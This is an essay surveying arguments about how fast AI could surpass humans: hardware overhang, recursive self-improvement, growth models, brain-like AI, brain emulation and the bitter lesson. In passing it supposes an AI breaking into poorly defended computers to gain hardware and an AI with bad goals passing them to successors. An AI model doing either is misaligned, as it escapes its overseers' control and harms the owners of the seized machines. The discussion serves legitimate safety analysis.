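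Hanson doubts the first premise. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints his example of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, which would help them build still better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team had the key insights years before almost anyone else, but it never became dramatically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concludes that tools also need "thousands of small insights," which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He thinks the same is true of minds. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he sees intelligence as a collection of many tools, none of them fully general, and thinks that several modest changes to the brain gave humans language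 and culture.

Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better software made the team's work easier but didn't make the team smarter, whereas an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. Engelbart also lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, so we can't tell how far his team would have gotten. Still, the example is decent evidence that having the central idea early isn't enough, and Yudkowsky's answer relies on self-improvement rather than on that idea.

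In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a different explanation for why chimpanzees are bad at developing technology. Evolution wasn't selecting them for that ability, so a modest change in what it favored could have made a huge difference to technology. AI developers, by contrast, want useful abilities from the beginning and should get partial versions of them along the way.

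### Spare computing power

The second argument doesn't require the AI to improve its own design:

1. When somebody finds a good method for strong AI, the world will already have far more computing power than the method needs.
2. An AI can spread onto that hardware quickly.
3. With more hardware, it will be much more capable.
4. Therefore, AI ability will rise sharply soon after the method works.

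People often call the unused capacity a hardware overhang. Vinge expected one because he thought the software would take so many false starts that computers would be substantially more powerful than brains by the time anyone got it right. Good expected nearly the opposite, because he put the cost of simulating every neuron at a hundred billion dollars and doubted that anyone would raise even that much without first seeing a working machine. There is no overhang if an AI already uses all the hardware its owners can afford.

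*Hard Takeoff* describes an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. It then rents a huge amount of computing power, or breaks into poorly defended computers on the internet. If it gets 10,000 times as much hardware but works only ten times as fast, the fifty-year plan takes five years, even before the AI benefits from any of the improvements. Yudkowsky contrasts this with human evolution, in which brain size grew about fivefold over five million years.

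More hardware doesn't always help this much. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would produce one human insight even after running for the equivalent of a thousand years. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. The third premise therefore depends on how good the method already is.

Christiano's best-known objection applies here too. He argues that someone will probably have a slightly worse AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. If the worse one is useful, people will pay to run it, and investors will buy more computers for it. A series of slightly worse systems would gradually use up the overhang, and the world would change a great deal before the best system arrived. Christiano therefore thinks a slower takeoff means *more* rapid change in the years before it.

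In a written discussion with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky replied that this is often true but irrelevant. The slightly worse AI may exist without persuading a company's board to spend a hundred million dollars on a larger version, so spending can jump even when the underlying technology doesn't.

Christiano's objection is stronger now than it would have been in 2008. The largest AI developers already train their systems on enormous numbers of chips, so less hardware would be idle when a new method arrived. But an overhang can also come from better software. If someone discovers how to run the same AI with a tenth of the computation, the same chips can suddenly run ten times as many copies.

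### Recursive self-improvement

Good's argument had two premises, and it needs a third:

1. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a capable enough AI can do it.
2. A better AI is better at this work as well.
3. The improvements don't run out or become too slow before AI is far beyond human level.
4. Therefore, once AI can do this work, its ability will rise faster and faster until it has left people far behind.

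Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first two. Most of the later dispute is about the third, and Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes three ways it could turn out. In the "intelligence fizzle," each gain takes exponentially more work than the last, so millions of machine geniuses achieve little more than one. In the "intelligence combustion," AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. In the "intelligence explosion," one AI quickly reinvests its gains and far surpasses everyone else.

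Yudkowsky favors the third outcome mainly because of human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it rose, each step should have taken far longer than the one before. But going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. An AI working deliberately on its own design should do better than random mutation. The evolutionary record is evidence against a steep rise in difficulty below the human level, but it can't show how difficulty changes above that level. Yudkowsky also admits that he has greatly simplified the comparison, and that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger over time.

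Yudkowsky thinks that a self-improving AI will either get stuck or take off, and is unlikely to improve at a comfortable pace in between. In the 2008 debate he illustrated this with a processor that performs two billion steps per second. A takeoff that needs fewer than 10¹⁵ sequential steps would finish within six days, and one that needs more than 10¹⁹ would take at least 160 years. The range between these figures is a small part of all the possible numbers of steps, so he thinks the actual number is unlikely to fall within it. He called this a naive version of the argument, and it is weak. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that an AI starts out on the human timescale, because people do the early research and build the parts.

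Kurzweil's shopping-mall argument is that a machine with only average human ability can't improve itself much. Yudkowsky doesn't really disagree, since he expects the main takeoff to begin when an AI could rewrite a standard AI textbook. They disagree more about how long it would take an AI to get from average human ability to that level.

### A simple growth model

A short equation shows how much depends on the third premise:

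*dI/dt = k · Iᵃ*

Here *I* is the AI's intelligence, *dI/dt* is how fast it is rising, and *k* sets the initial speed. The exponent *a* describes how strongly the AI's present intelligence speeds up further progress. If *I* doubles, progress becomes about 1.4 times as fast when *a* is 0.5, twice as fast when *a* is 1, and 2.8 times as fast when *a* is 1.5. Starting with *I* = 1 and *k* = 0.5 a year:

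| Years from the start | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 3.9 | 3.90 | 7.03 | 1,600 |

When *a* is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. When it is 1.5, the solution is *I* = 1/(1 − *t*/4)², which becomes infinite at year four. The infinity means that the equation must stop describing reality before then.

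The exponent *a* combines the effort and the difficulty in Bostrom's equation. Better research raises it, and harder problems lower it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) discusses a version from economics in which *a* = 1 + λ − β. This version measures efficiency rather than intelligence, and it assumes that AI can already do research as well as people. λ is how much extra researchers help, given that they sometimes duplicate one another's work, and β is how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.6, the equation reaches infinity when β is 0.4 (*a* = 1.2) but never does when β is 0.8 (*a* = 0.8).

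We can't use the model to find the real value of *a*, because *a* is an input. It is also difficult to measure. After one year, the three columns in the table differ by only 14 percent from lowest to highest, which is less than the likely error in any measurement of intelligence. And *a* could change, since an AI might make easy progress for a while and then run into harder problems. So we can't be sure what will happen later, even though evaluators have begun to measure acceleration at AI companies.

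Intelligence also has no natural unit. If one laboratory measures an AI's intelligence as *I* and another measures the same AI's as *I*², an exponent of 0.5 in the first laboratory's equation becomes 0.75 in the second's. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential if we measure the odds of beating a given opponent. Switching between these scales doesn't change whether the equation reaches infinity, but it can change whether growth looks exponential before then.

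Yudkowsky declined to make numerical forecasts in 2008. He thought that bottlenecks, sudden windfalls and new insights would disrupt any smooth curve, and that self-improvement would magnify even small irregularities.

### Limits from experiments and hardware

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but real AI development happens in rounds. Someone designs a new system, trains it, tests it, and then uses it to help design the next. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. He proves that, however large the gain from each round, growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

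A scenario from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows why. Suppose computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the computers now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Now suppose each doubling must take at least three months because a factory has to make the new chips. Once doublings reach that limit, speed doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. A hard takeoff is therefore still possible, even though speed can no longer become infinite.

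Improvements to AI differ greatly in how quickly they can be made. Ord estimates that replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, while improving the main training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of improvements to make that way. AIs doing research would have to run experiments to learn which ideas work, and each experiment uses computing power, so a million of them sharing one cluster of computers might spend most of their time waiting.

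Yudkowsky answers that an AI would choose the quickest investments and wouldn't wait for new chip factories. He compares an improvement that multiplies ability by 100 in a year with one that multiplies it by 1.001 every hour. The hourly one is better because repeating it for a year multiplies ability by more than 6,000. He also thinks people make poor use of the experimental data they already have, so a better researcher would need fewer new experiments.

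This is a good reply to the claim that everything must wait for hardware, but it assumes that the AI can keep finding small, quick improvements for long enough. The AI would also still need large training runs to test changes whose value only appears at that scale. On balance, these limits make an explosion within hours much less plausible than one that takes months or a few years. Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over the research, then settle at a high exponential rate, and eventually level off.

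### What sudden arrival would mean in practice

People might get little warning. Vinge expected even the researchers to be surprised, though there could be signs if AI behaves like Turing's pile. Just below the pile's threshold, a small push already has large effects. Similarly, AI might speed up research tenfold and then a hundredfold before it could continue the research alone. The time to respond would depend on how quickly AI passed through that stage. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

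One developer might also get far ahead. In the growth model, a constant six-month lead can be a minor advantage or an overwhelming one, depending on *a*. If *a* is 0.5, the leader is 1.23 times as capable as its rival after one year and 1.16 times after three, so its relative lead slowly shrinks. If *a* is 1, the leader stays 1.28 times as capable. If *a* is 1.5, it is 2.25 times as capable after three years and 36 times at year 3.9.

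Hanson thinks leads this large are unlikely, because competitors copy one another, share standards and buy parts from the same suppliers. He notes that farming and industry produced winners with much smaller advantages than earlier transitions had, which he thinks is mainly because information spread more easily. The model leaves all of this out. Yudkowsky replied in the debate that AI projects with very different designs would have less to copy from one another, and that projects with different values would be less willing to share.

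Finally, there would be less time to correct mistakes. Companies normally learn from the faults of one system before they release a much stronger one. If a company in the model releases a new system every six months and *a* is 1.5, the first release is 31 percent more capable than its predecessor, but the release at three and a half years is four times as capable as its predecessor. Ord points out that safety research and public debate may not speed up as much as AI development, and that an AI with bad goals could deliberately pass them on to its successors. CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, warns that in a fast takeoff "we might only get one chance to get things right."

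None of these dangers requires infinite growth, or even accelerating growth. If AI made progress a steady ten times faster, a decade of advances would arrive every year. Ord lists several possible responses, including limits on how much AI's ability may rise in a month and compulsory pauses at particular levels of ability. Fermi's team did something similar in Chicago when it gradually withdrew the rod holding back the reaction, checking the instruments after each step.

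## The view that studying the brain will itself lead to one decisive discovery

Steven Byrnes thinks the idea missing from strong AI is one the brain already uses. Most others who expect strong AI to arrive suddenly don't expect neuroscience to supply that idea. In 2005 Kurzweil counted hundreds of brain regions, each with methods for engineers to learn, but Byrnes thinks one learning algorithm accounts for most of the brain's intelligence. He thinks whoever finds it will be very close to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

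### One algorithm in the cortex

Byrnes starts from cortical uniformity, a theory from the 1970s that the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning procedure. In Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes recalls hearing about it in 2019 on a podcast with the computer engineer Jeff Hawkins, who said he was well on his way to working out the procedure and using it to build strong AI. Byrnes doubts that Hawkins is close. But nobody in AI safety seemed to be asking what would follow if the theory was right, so Byrnes taught himself neuroscience to find out.

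The best-known evidence comes from a 2000 study of ferrets, described in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an earlier essay on the same theme. Researchers rerouted the nerve pathways from the ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. That area developed the edge-detecting cells normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not quite as well as usual. Similarly, some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening for echoes, which they process largely in "visual" cortex. So one area of cortex can take over another's function. This doesn't show whether the shared procedure is simple, or whether AI researchers already have something equivalent.

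In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence," and that companies make up for it with huge amounts of computation and engineering. A person who tries an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets better at it within hours, without any redesign of their brain. Byrnes expects that one AI design could learn any job in the same way.

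Byrnes guesses that such an AI could learn from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this AI would take about 2 × 10²². In practice, he expects developers to use about ten data-center chips, which would need a little over three weeks at 10¹⁵ operations per second each. One commenter estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that rate, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

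Byrnes also thinks that once this kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. The transition might take two years, or it might happen during one training run.

Byrnes's main reason is that language models and brain-like AI learn differently. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which takes them quickly to something like human ability but gives them little help in going further. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and making it superhuman takes very little more. He argues that anything that could stop a brain-like AI from becoming superintelligent would have stopped it earlier, before it could use language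 or do useful intellectual work. Once it could do these things, its developers could add neurons, speed it up or make copies.

### How a flinch becomes attached to the idea of a spider

A learning algorithm also needs goals, and Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* series assigns more than 90 percent of the brain to the learning subsystem, which starts out knowing almost nothing. *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 3. Two subsystems* lists the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum among the learning subsystem's parts. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and produces reflexes and rewards.

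This raises a puzzle. Genes can build a circuit that reacts to a small shape moving fast, but they can't contain the idea of a podcast, or know which neurons will come to represent "spider" in a particular person's cortex. Yet people feel ashamed of mistakes they make on podcasts, and shiver when somebody mentions spiders. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs the organization Convergent Research, goes through Byrnes's answer in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*:

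1. Something small and dark skitters toward you. The superior colliculus, an innate visual system in the brainstem, detects it without any help from the cortex.
2. The steering subsystem makes you flinch and produces a negative reward.
3. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Each flinch, or failure to flinch, corrects the prediction.
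4. The cortex has meanwhile learned the concept of a spider. The neurons for that concept are often active just before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on them.
5. Somebody says there is a spider on your back. You haven't seen anything move, but the words activate the concept, the concept activates the predictor, and the steering subsystem reacts.

The third and fourth steps do most of the work, and a toy version shows how. Suppose the predictor has three inputs, for the concepts "spider," "kitchen" and "garden," and each starts with a weight of zero. The prediction is the sum of the weights of whichever concepts are active. After each event, those weights move by half of the error:

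| Event | Flinch? | Prediction | Spider | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | Yes (1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Kitchen, no spider | No (0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Spider in the garden | Yes (1) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen, no spider | No (0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

After four events, the word "spider" alone produces a prediction of 0.75, and the kitchen barely affects the prediction. The steering subsystem still has no concept of a spider and only receives a signal that a flinch is likely. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, Byrnes notes that a hardwired flinch has the advantage of working from birth, whereas a predictor has to learn from experience.

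Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors, and he thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them. One predicts how rewarding a thought or plan will turn out to be, which makes it the critic in what AI researchers call actor-critic reinforcement learning. The actor proposes something to do, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The brain or program then compares that estimate with what happens:

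*error = reward received + value of the new situation − value predicted*

Suppose you go down to the cellar expecting nothing in particular (0) and meet a spider (−8). If nothing else follows, the error is −8. If the critic corrects half of each error, the cellar's value falls to −4. After a second spider, the error is −4 and the value falls to −6. From these errors, the critic learns to predict a worse outcome and the actor learns to propose the cellar less often.

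According to *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, a brain-like AI would resemble a "model-based" version of this, one that can imagine a plan's consequences before acting, with a critic that predicts many things besides reward. For example, you can picture going down with a flashlight, find that this seems less unpleasant, and do it without meeting a third spider first.

### Marblestone's case for reward functions

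Marblestone accepts most of this model but draws a different lesson from it. In an essay for Asterisk, he says AI research has three main ingredients: a network's architecture, its learning rule, and the training signals that determine what it learns. He thinks AI has largely mastered the first two and neglected the third. A language model's basic training signal is very simple, since the model only has to predict the next word or piece of a word. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced the equivalent of a long program, with different training signals for different brain areas at different ages.

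Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. He proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger it when an animal detects a little danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling or play fighting. Researchers have found circuits of this kind in tickled rats. In his account, a baby laughs at peekaboo, and an adult laughs at an awkward remark because the brain's predictors have become linked to more abstract concepts.

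There is also some anatomical evidence. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if evolution had put most of its special-purpose design into steering and left the cortex fairly generic. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send separate signals to different compartments of the fly's associative learning center. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird is copying, but these error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate.

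This is good evidence that brains use many training signals, but much weaker evidence that these signals are why people learn so well. Squirrels have elaborate instincts too, and many of the cell types in a mouse's hypothalamus presumably deal with temperature, thirst and mating. Marblestone himself says the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and that testing them would probably take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

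If Marblestone is right, there might be one important principle to discover, that learned predictors connect innate signals to concepts. But Byrnes has already proposed it, and nobody has built strong AI from it. If the brain's power depends on the signals themselves, researchers have hundreds or thousands of things to find, each of which could improve AI a little. That is much closer to Kurzweil's accumulation than to Byrnes's sudden arrival.

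Byrnes avoids this conclusion because he thinks the cortex's algorithm makes people capable, while the steering subsystem determines what they want. In his view, an AI would need some reward function, but one much simpler than a human's could still produce a very capable machine. A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, was closer to Marblestone's view. The commenter thought that the cortex does roughly what language models do, and that strong AI will need extra parts attached to a language model rather than a new algorithm.

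### Whether AI researchers already have the algorithm

Another commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex." Real neurons can't carry out the standard training method for artificial networks in its usual form, so researchers might fail to recognize a familiar algorithm in the brain. The commenter also pointed out that several quite different network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models. Perhaps there is no secret to find, and most further gains will come from scale. Someone else replied that all these designs could share a limitation.

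A related dispute concerns how much data AI needs. A twelve-year-old has heard perhaps a hundred million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a post from June 2026, argues that most such comparisons are unfair. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent almost two decades learning to see, move and predict what other people will do, and was born with a brain already shaped by evolution.

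Byrnes replied that he had already allowed for this. He imagines giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then thirty hours of driving lessons. If any existing algorithm could become a good driver this way, he argues, somebody would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what self-driving companies did. The post's author agreed that a few ideas are missing but didn't expect them to be exotic, and gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of one existing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Byrnes also noted that more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as intelligent as anyone else, so the amount of sensory data can't be the main explanation for human intelligence.

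Making the models bigger doesn't close the gap either. A reader of the post brought up a calculation by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Marblestone. It uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the errors of language models in 2022:

*error = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

*N* is the number of weights in the network, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large network would eliminate the middle term. If the original network had the best balance of size and data, the last term could then grow to about 1.8 times its old value without increasing the total error. With the published β of 0.28, the network could reach the same error with about an eighth of the data (1.8 raised to the power 1/0.28 is a little over 8). The child's advantage in the word comparison is much larger, at more than a hundred thousandfold.

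This supports Byrnes's claim that the human brain isn't just a larger version of today's networks. But the rest of the gap could come from better training signals, evolved assumptions about the world, or a dozen modest changes to the algorithm.

### Training and culture

Byrnes argues that no current theory of the cortex is both correct and complete, because researchers could turn such a theory into a simulation that does science and founds companies, and no such simulation exists. A critic objected that even a perfect algorithm would do nothing interesting without the right experience. Children learn language and much else from adults, in a world full of books and tools, and the critic knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without human company.

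Byrnes accepted part of this and changed his wording to say only that a correct theory *could* be turned into such a simulation. But he doesn't expect the training to be hard to arrange, and guesses that existing virtual environments and free access to the internet, especially YouTube, would be enough.

He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created after schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s. Nobody had taught them a language with grammar that they could imitate. This is a strong example of people going beyond their data, but the children needed one another, and those who arrived later built on what the earlier ones had made. An AI may also need a community and time. Its developers could provide both by running many copies at high speed, but they would have to get this right too.

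### Language models have kept improving

In 2025, Byrnes wrote that language models would never become superintelligent, whatever their makers added, and that we would probably find out soon. The models have improved a great deal since then. In June 2026 he said he regretted using the word "plateau" in an earlier essay about their limits. He now compares them to chess programs, which get stronger with every version but still can't do anything except play chess. Language models might keep improving at many things, he says, but always be bad at others that matter.

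Byrnes's position is coherent but harder to test than a prediction of a plateau, and he has never published his full argument for it. The clearest test he has offered is whether an AI can build a billion-dollar company on its own.

Byrnes uses the study of cause and effect to explain how a simple algorithm could stay hidden for so long. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple and elegant framework. He expects people to discover the next kind of AI too, with language models helping only as search engines and programming tools do. If language models did most of the research instead, the new AI might arrive sooner, but he says he isn't sure he would care, because his main concern is what happens afterward.

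In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long it would take to replace language models, if they need replacing. By this rule of thumb, something that has lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more. The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the chance of an equally important advance is 25 percent within three years and 50 percent within nine. Byrnes's guess for his new kind of AI is "probably 5 to 25 years." Alexander thinks AI companies will look for a new method when the old one stops improving, and that progress will then continue at about the same rate rather than jump.

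### Would one discovery be enough?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed case against a sudden jump. He pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes a modern language model work, but researchers still took years to get from the basic idea to today's systems, so a simple core doesn't guarantee quick results.

Byrnes asked what could slow progress once the new AI was doing impressive things. Greenblatt answered that early versions would be inefficient. The first one might need a thousand times as much computation as a brain, so a large company would build it long before anyone could train one on a gaming card. Developers could also combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make it useful earlier and the change more gradual.

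The answer depends partly on how long the thousandfold improvement would take. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, written in 2026, Byrnes quotes an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take ten halvings, or almost seven years. Byrnes thinks such estimates are misleading and that the real gains depend on features of language models that a brain-like AI wouldn't share. He also predicts a "neuroscience overhang," in which researchers who understand the main algorithm can search 100,000 existing papers for whatever smaller tricks they still need.

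A different objection is that evolution had to build the brain in small, useful steps, so the brain's algorithm may consist of, say, twenty separate innovations. AI researchers who found five of them might have a weak or very expensive version of strong AI. But as another commenter pointed out, people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Inventors improved the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may find that it does nothing until the last part is in.

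Byrnes says early versions don't bother him, because the first few parts of a brain wouldn't do anything that language models can't. He also doubts these parts would improve language models, since AI researchers already know about the brain's other learning methods and use them where they help. I find this the least convincing of his replies. He assumes that the cortex's algorithm is a single thing whose parts are nearly worthless alone, which is what the argument is supposed to establish.

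Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance to the extreme case of a small team with fewer than 32 high-end chips going from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. Byrnes's view doesn't depend on a transition that fast, since his range extends to two years. Greenblatt also thought that the enormous investment in AI was evidence for a gradual arrival, with a strength of about two to one, because people who expected a gradual arrival had predicted that investment. Evidence of that strength should lower someone's confidence in a sudden arrival from 50 percent to 33 percent, but from 90 percent only to 82 percent.

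### The last missing part of a brain emulation

Whole brain emulation could also arrive suddenly, and it wouldn't require anyone to discover the brain's principles. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008, divides the task into three parts: scanning a brain in enough detail, interpreting the scans as a working model of its neurons and connections, and running the model on a powerful enough computer. Emulation requires all three, so how abruptly it appears depends on which part matures last.

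If computing power is the last requirement to be met, people should get plenty of warning. Researchers would already have good scans and models, and would emulate an insect, then a mouse, then a monkey as computers improved. The first human emulation might run slowly on one of the world's most expensive machines.

If scanning or interpretation is the last technology to mature, the computing power to run emulations will already exist. Suppose an emulation needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and one data center can perform 10²¹ per second by the time the missing technique is developed. That data center could immediately run a thousand copies of the first emulated person. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that society might then have little time to prepare.

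*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) estimates that modeling neurons as simple units that fire pulses would take 10¹⁸ operations per second, including the electrical behavior within each cell would take 10²², and adding chemistry would take 10²⁵. The fastest supercomputers passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. If the simplest model is good enough, computing power is no longer the main obstacle, and scanning and interpretation will probably be the last problems solved. If the chemistry matters, computing power could still be the bottleneck.

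Interpretation seems the most likely source of a surprise, because a small mistake in a model of a synapse would be repeated about a hundred trillion times. An emulation with such a mistake might produce only seizures, then work almost as soon as the mistake was corrected. But the same correction should also make emulations of smaller brains work. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, so unless scanning had become extremely cheap, researchers would probably have a working mouse emulation for some time before they had a human one. The last-missing-part argument is therefore stronger support for the claim that emulation could surprise the public than for the claim that it would surprise researchers.

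### If partial findings come first

Emulation may never arrive, because research toward it could produce another kind of AI first. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that this could be "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Byrnes gives a reason to expect this order when he says that learning enough about the brain to build brain-like AI is "a dramatically easier task" than understanding it completely. Similarly, an engineer can train a network to recognize photographs without being able to explain what each connection does.

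The order of discovery matters for safety. A good emulation of a kind person would copy the kindness too. If researchers work out the learning subsystem first, they will have a machine that can learn almost anything but lacks the innate signals behind compassion, shame and friendship. One commenter suggested making a group of brain-like AIs that were both brilliant and unusually kind. Byrnes thinks that would require knowing how the steering subsystem produces kindness, which nobody knows.

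He therefore works on reverse-engineering human social instincts, hoping that programmers could write something similar into an AI's reward function. He told Shapira that he didn't yet have a viable plan. He thinks brain-like AI is coming but doesn't welcome it, and compares himself to someone who works on earthquake safety. He also doubts that regulation could control it. Governments can monitor a few giant data centers, but they would struggle to stop researchers from publishing experiments on small models, and once the algorithm was public, too many people could afford to run it. If superintelligence follows within two years of the first impressive result, safety researchers have to do most of their work while this kind of AI still looks unimportant.

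Byrnes's reasoning implies that some neuroscience is riskier than the rest, because work on the hypothalamus could help people design safer motives for AI, while a correct account of the cortex's algorithm would mostly make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Marblestone wants large projects that map the whole brain, which would advance both kinds of research.

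## The view that strong AI does not need the brain

Kurzweil and Byrnes both expect strong AI to use something that the brain already does. Others think engineers can build it with methods of their own. They argue from the history of AI, and especially from language models, which learned to hold a conversation without the detailed models of brain regions that Kurzweil was counting on.

### The bitter lesson

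The historical argument comes from Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs and keep losing to people who use simpler methods and more computation. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The amount of computation that a given sum of money buys grows exponentially.
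2. Search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning from data can both use as much computation as anyone can supply.
3. Built-in human knowledge helps at first. Later it stops helping, and it complicates the program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
4. Therefore, over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, search and learning win.

The argument depends heavily on the third premise. Suppose a chess program with expert rules plays as well as a plain search program that has ten times the hardware. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the plain program will reach that level on the smaller hardware budget in under seven years. But the expert program can run on the faster computers too, so it will keep its lead unless its rules limit how much it gains from them.

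Sutton cites several cases as evidence that they do get in the way. In 1997 a program based on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves had similar success at Go. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical Markov models beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers spent years designing detectors for edges and shapes, then dropped them for neural networks that learn their own.

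This is a strong record, though the winning programs relied more on human knowledge than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, scored positions with a formula its engineers tuned by hand with help from grandmasters. Sutton also picked fields where success is easy to judge and data is plentiful. The lesson might not carry over to a field with neither advantage.

Sutton's argument also needs an extra step to support a conclusion about the brain. He objects to building in "how we think we think," such as researchers' ideas about space or objects, and wants to build in only the methods that can discover such things. That counts against Kurzweil's 2005 plan, which would have added the special methods of several hundred brain regions, but not against Byrnes, because if the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, that algorithm is the kind of method Sutton wants people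 to look for.

### How a transformer handles a sentence

The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is better evidence that engineers can make progress without copying the brain, because it does several things that neurons don't seem to do. Suppose a language model has to continue the text "Ann dropped the vase and it".

1. The program splits the text into tokens, which here are single words, and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers set during training.
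2. It adds a position tag to each vector to mark it as first, second and so on. Without the tags, "Ann dropped the vase" and "the vase dropped Ann" would give the program the same collection of vectors.
3. It multiplies each word's vector by learned weights to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help with this word, the key describes what information the word offers, and the value is that information.
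4. It compares the query for "it" with the key of every word so far and turns the results into shares that add up to 100 percent.
5. It mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "it," which now carries information about the vase.
6. Ordinary artificial neurons process each word's vector separately. The program then repeats steps 3 to 6 through dozens of layers, each with its own weights.
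7. From the final vector for "it," the program calculates a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, perhaps "shattered," adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text.

Steps 4 and 5 are called attention. To compare a query with a key, the program multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

*share of a word = e^(query · key) / the sum of e^(query · key) over all the words*

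Suppose each vector has only two entries, the first for things and the second for people. The query for "it" is (2, 0), the key for "vase" is (1.5, 0), the key for "Ann" is (0, 1), and the other four keys are (0, 0). "Vase" scores 2 × 1.5 = 3 and everything else scores 0. Since e³ is about 20 and e⁰ is 1, "vase" gets 20/25, or 80 percent, and each of the other five words gets 4 percent. Real models use much longer vectors, and nobody chooses what the entries mean.

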